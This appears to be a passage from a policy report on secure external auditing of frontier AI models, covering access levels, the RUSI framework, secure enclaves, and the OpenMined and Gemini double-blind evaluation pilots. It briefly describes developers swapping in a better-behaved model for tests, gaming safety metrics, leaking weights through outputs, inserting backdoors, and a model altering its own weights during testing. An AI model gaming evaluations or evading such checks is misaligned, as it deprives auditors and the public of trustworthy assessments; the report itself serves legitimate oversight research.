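Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide Level 2 access now. They reported that no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026. None of their levels requires remote computation. They treat APIs and secure enclaves as ways to reduce the risk of deeper access, and say privacy tools probably need to become more efficient and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. But they list dependable privacy tools as one of the circumstances in which Level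 3 might be suitable, so better remote systems could strengthen the case for requesting it.

None of the levels is specifically for de facto white-box access. An auditor who runs a probe on the activations and receives one number has used a Level 3 technique without seeing any Level 3 material, so a company and a regulator could disagree about which level of access the auditor had.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, adopted the same three levels in May 2026. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examined access from a security perspective, drawing on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, governments and elsewhere. They ask developers and evaluators to agree on common terms, standards for granting, monitoring and ending access, and ways to learn from incidents, but they don't try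 to define how much access is sufficient.

Google supported the project. According to Casper and colleagues, Google had told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

The RUSI framework centres on a table that rates how much each type of access adds to risks such as model theft, tampering and accidental leaks. Hurel and colleagues find some risk even in black-box access, because someone can train an imitation on the model's replies. They consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous type of access, since an intruder could remove its safeguards or insert a backdoor. They base the ratings on expert judgement and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

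Remote computation is optional in Hurel and colleagues' proposal too. Their measures to prevent theft include secure enclaves and environments that block exports, alongside ordinary ones such as logging sessions, screening staff and requiring evaluators to destroy data. They also suggest fine-tuning in a sandbox, an isolated environment that would keep an auditor's changes away from the model the public uses. They mention neither PySyft nor OpenMined.

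In their table, Hurel and colleagues rate access by what the auditor works with, without accounting for how little information may be released. Reading a model's internals gets a high rating for theft risk. A developer who applied the table directly would give that rating to the medicine audit, which reads activations on the company's own server and releases two numbers. Hurel and colleagues say the ratings can change with the context, so an auditor could argue for a lower one.

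## From 2024: testing private models with private questions

Most proposals for deeper access protect the developer's secrets, but auditors also have secrets to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Position* that an external evaluation is hard to trust unless both sides can keep their secrets. They criticise OpenMined's 2023 design because the developer reads and approves all of the auditor's code. They find a similar gap in Casper and colleagues' proposals.

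### What auditors need to hide

Bucknall and colleagues define the problem using two sets for each side: the things it wants to keep private and the things it requires from the other side. If one side requires something that the other wants to keep private, they have a privacy problem. If this happens in both directions, they have a mutual privacy problem. The sets can contain facts, files and assurances, for example that the information received is accurate.

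The most obvious thing for an auditor to keep secret is its test questions. A developer might train on them, and some, such as questions about cyberattacks, may contain dangerous information. The auditor may also want to hide what it measures. If a developer knows that the auditor will score its safety filter only by the share of dangerous requests blocked, it can get a perfect score by making the filter block everything.

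Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal. Some of the company's cars had software that recognised the official emissions test from details such as the position of the steering wheel, and let the emission controls underperform the rest of the time. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it controls the model and usually knows when a test is taking place. It could give the auditor a cautious version and sell customers a more obliging one. So the auditor also needs to know that the test was run on the model customers use.

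The developer wants to know that the auditor is keeping to the agreed limits and protecting what it learns. The easiest way to check is to watch everything the auditor does, but this exposes the questions, which the developer has no particular need to read.

An auditor who tests a model through an API has to rely on the developer's promise not to keep the questions. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether external evaluators get this, or whether anyone could verify it. The makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

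It is less clear how often confidential questions leak. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on a test of a Google model, cites a study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models were trained on leaked benchmark data. That doesn't show that any developer trained on questions an auditor had sent in confidence. In its announcement of the test, Google says that contracts and zero-logging rules have long kept outside evaluators' prompts confidential.

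Secrecy by auditors also has drawbacks. After the evaluator now called METR tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about METR's method. Outsiders also can't easily judge the quality of a test they can't see. Bucknall and colleagues propose giving auditors more information about the model to address the first problem, and having an independent body accredit evaluators to address the second.

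### How an enclave can protect both sides

Bucknall and colleagues consider three remedies: a neutral intermediary who sees everything, cryptographic proofs, and special hardware. They note that existing designs based on cryptographic proofs still let the model's owner see the whole audit. OpenMined and its partners chose a hardware remedy, the secure enclave.

Anyone who runs a program on somebody else's computer takes two risks. The operator can read whatever is in the machine's memory, and can run a different program from the one requested and send back false results.

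Enclaves reduce both risks with keys held inside the chip. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and encrypts the enclave's memory with it, so an operator who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

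The enclave shows which program it is running by producing an attestation, a signed report containing a hash of each layer of its software. Encryption alone doesn't show this. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint. The user sends a random number with the request and checks that it comes back in the report, so the operator can't pass off an old report as new.

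The fingerprint is useful only if the user knows which source code it belongs to. Ideally the code is public and the builds are reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same code gets an identical file. The user can then read the code, compile it and compare fingerprints. The code also has to be safe. If it allowed remote login, for example, an administrator could change the program after the user had checked the attestation.

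Trask and colleagues use a classic puzzle to show how two parties can use an enclave. Two millionaires want to find out who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short public program that accepts two balances, outputs the name of the richer person and deletes everything. One of them starts it in an enclave, and both check the attestation and then send in their balances. In an audit, the weights and the test questions replace the balances.

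Both parties still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because the lowest layers of its software are closed. They also have to assume that the manufacturer and the cloud provider won't collude against them.

An attestation of the software doesn't show that the auditor is testing the real model either. The owner uploads the weights as data after the software has started, and could upload a better-behaved version. The enclave could compute a hash of the weights it received, but the auditor would need a trustworthy hash from the public service to compare it with. Bucknall and colleagues think robust proof that the tested and public versions match may be possible in the longer term. They suggest that, until then, developers give each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about its design. This would make it easier to define swapping models as a breach of contract, but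 a dishonest developer could still put the wrong identifier on a model.

### A rehearsal with GPT-2

OpenMined tried the arrangement in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues call it the first practical two-organisation test of the enclave in NVIDIA's H100, a processor widely used for AI. The test used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's private models and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's private questions, so neither side risked anything confidential.

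Anthropic and the institute each ran a PySyft Datasite. A third machine, on Microsoft's Azure cloud, provided the enclave. A researcher wrote the evaluation using mock assets and submitted it to both organisations. Both reviewed and signed the code, and could check the enclave through attestation services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA. The two Datasites then sent the model and the questions to the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave ran the code, returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

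The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the assets, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. The participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

The split would differ in a real evaluation, since thousands of questions take longer to run than five. The 28 minutes also exclude the time each organisation needed to get permission to take part. Trask and colleagues say they wanted to assess this, but give no figure for it. Participants thought there was too much technical detail and asked for something like the lock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it.

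The pilot also exposed the model's full architecture to the researcher. This was harmless with GPT-2, whose design is public, but few companies would accept it for a commercial model. Bucknall and colleagues made this criticism in 2025 and added that the pilot had covered only benchmarking, the simplest kind of evaluation.

### The Gemini tests

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that two outside evaluators had separately tested its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model in an enclave. It called the method double-blind evaluation, because the evaluator can't see the weights and the developer can't see the questions.

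The first was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 to promote external audits of leading AI models, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a think tank that doesn't aim to become the auditor itself, though it planned some pilot audits.

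AVERI's questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private test prompts per language. For the Gemini test, MLCommons supplied prompts from a reserve that no model had processed. These prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

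Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran the second test with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. The technical report describes the AVERI test's set-up in some detail but includes little else about Singapore's test.

Trask and colleagues set out the general procedure in seven steps:

1. The model's owner gathers the weights and the code that runs them, the evaluator gathers the questions and the scoring code, and they agree to work together.
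2. One of them starts an enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Each party asks the enclave for its attestation.
4. If their programs need to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the questions. For a standard chatbot interface, they can skip this.
5. Each party uploads its code and private assets.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it.
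7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one or both of them, as agreed beforehand.

In the basic PySyft workflow, the owner sees the result before the evaluator does. Here, the enclave can send the result directly to the evaluator. The owner can still refuse to approve the code, but has to decide before knowing the result.

Mutual review is harder when the code is secret too. The code that runs a model reveals its architecture, and scoring code can reveal an evaluator's method. Trask and colleagues propose that each side black out the sensitive parts. Even a very original model is built from elementary operations, such as adding two grids of numbers, which are in public software libraries and reveal nothing about the model on their own. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed allow-list. None of these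 functions can send data out of the enclave, so reviewers would at least know that the hidden code can't either.

Neither Google's announcement nor the technical report gives the model's scores or the number of questions. The tests gave the public no new information about whether Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is safe, but did show that two organisations could complete the procedure with assets they cared about, which the 2024 pilot had not shown.

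### Could Google have seen the questions?

In the announcement, Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports a weaker claim.

The biggest gap was that some of Google's code ran in the enclave without an allow-list restricting it, and nobody outside Google could inspect it. Gemini's code uses proprietary components, and the team decided that replacing them with open-source ones would take too much engineering. Google told AVERI about the gap, and AVERI accepted it. The allow-list was supposed to let an evaluator trust code it couldn't read, but for this part of the code AVERI had to trust Google.

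The attestation was also weaker than ideal. The enclave ran on Confidential Space, a Google Cloud product. Google publishes the source code and expected fingerprints of the product's operating system, and outsiders have validated its build process. However, outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds, because each one takes a private signing key as an input. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report.

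These gaps matter more because Google wasn't only the cloud provider. An enclave is meant to protect its users from the machine's operator, assuming the operator and the chip manufacturer don't collude. In the Gemini tests, the operator also owned the model, so it had the most to gain from seeing the questions. Intel and NVIDIA made the protected chips, so some of the protection didn't depend on Google. But Google supplied the model, some unseen code, the cloud and the service that verified the enclave.

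There is no sign that Google looked at the questions. The set-up also protects against accidents much better than an ordinary API, where prompts can be recorded because someone forgot to turn off a log. To read the prompts in the enclave, Google would probably have had to hide something in its code or tamper with its own services. An evaluator who mainly fears accidental contamination could reasonably accept that risk, but one who suspects the developer of cheating should ask for stronger safeguards.

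The 2024 rehearsal was in one respect closer to what a suspicious evaluator would want, because Microsoft hosted the enclave and NVIDIA helped to verify it, and neither company owned the model or the questions. To do the same, Google would have to load its weights into a competitor's data centre and rely on the enclave as much as it asks evaluators to.

The participants wrote the technical report themselves. Half of its 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including Andrew Trask, who lists both Google and OpenMined. OpenMined also thanks Google for early funding and support. The report openly discusses the weaknesses of the set-up, but an independent security evaluation would be more convincing.

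### From questions to activations

The AVERI test used prompts and outputs, as a test through an API would. In the general design, the evaluator receives only aggregate scores, but AVERI decrypted the model's replies and its staff judged them. The enclave protected the questions, but the reported tests did not demonstrate white-box auditing.

An enclave could in principle run white-box code as well. But the company relies on code review to catch programs that leak weights through harmless-looking numbers, and it can't review code the auditor has redacted. An allow-list doesn't solve this, because copying a weight into the answer takes only ordinary arithmetic.

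The company could limit the size of the answer instead. In the invented audit of medicine doses, the program examined the chatbot's activations on 5,000 questions and returned two counts. Suppose the auditor hides all of the program except its last lines, which allow it to return only two whole numbers between 0 and 5,000. There are about 25 million possible answers, so one run can reveal at most about 25 bits. A weight often takes up 16 bits, so even a malicious program could not leak two such weights in one run, and the company could cap the number of runs. This limit would not work for an auditor who needs to look through thousands of activations before deciding what to test.

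White-box code also has to refer to parts of the model, which may reveal the architecture. Trask and colleagues plan to hide the architecture with "deferred execution", in which the evaluator describes operations that the enclave later runs on the real model.

### Larger models and slower people

Google and its partners describe the tested model as "frontier-class". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) describes it as cost-efficient, fast and optimised for high-volume tasks such as translation and classification. The model was more than a year old when Google announced the tests, and it ran on a single H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

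The largest models won't fit on one processor. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 13 such processors for the weights alone. Each would have to run in a protected environment, with encrypted connections between them. The 2024 write-up warns that such clusters could leak in a new way, since the timing of messages between processors may reveal information about the model even when nobody can read them. It calls for more research on this before anyone scales up.

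Speed may be less of an obstacle. Both technical write-ups put the slowdown from running in an enclave at under 5%, but they cite NVIDIA for the figure and report no measurement of their own. That figure may not hold for a large cluster that has to encrypt traffic between machines.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could make it safer to test a model's hacking skills. They suggest that if the model altered its own weights or the software around it, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop at once. But the attestation they describe records each layer of software as it loads, so catching later changes would require further checks during the test.

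They regard legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Like the participants in 2024, they want a simple signal comparable to the browser's lock icon, backed by standard checks that need almost no human effort. The lock icon works because browsers apply shared rules about which certificates to accept, but evaluators and developers have no such rules yet.

In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the two organizations will use PySyft and later tools to study evaluations in which the model, data or benchmark has to stay confidential. NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI's effects, for example on workers' productivity. The announcement doesn't name a developer or model that they will test.
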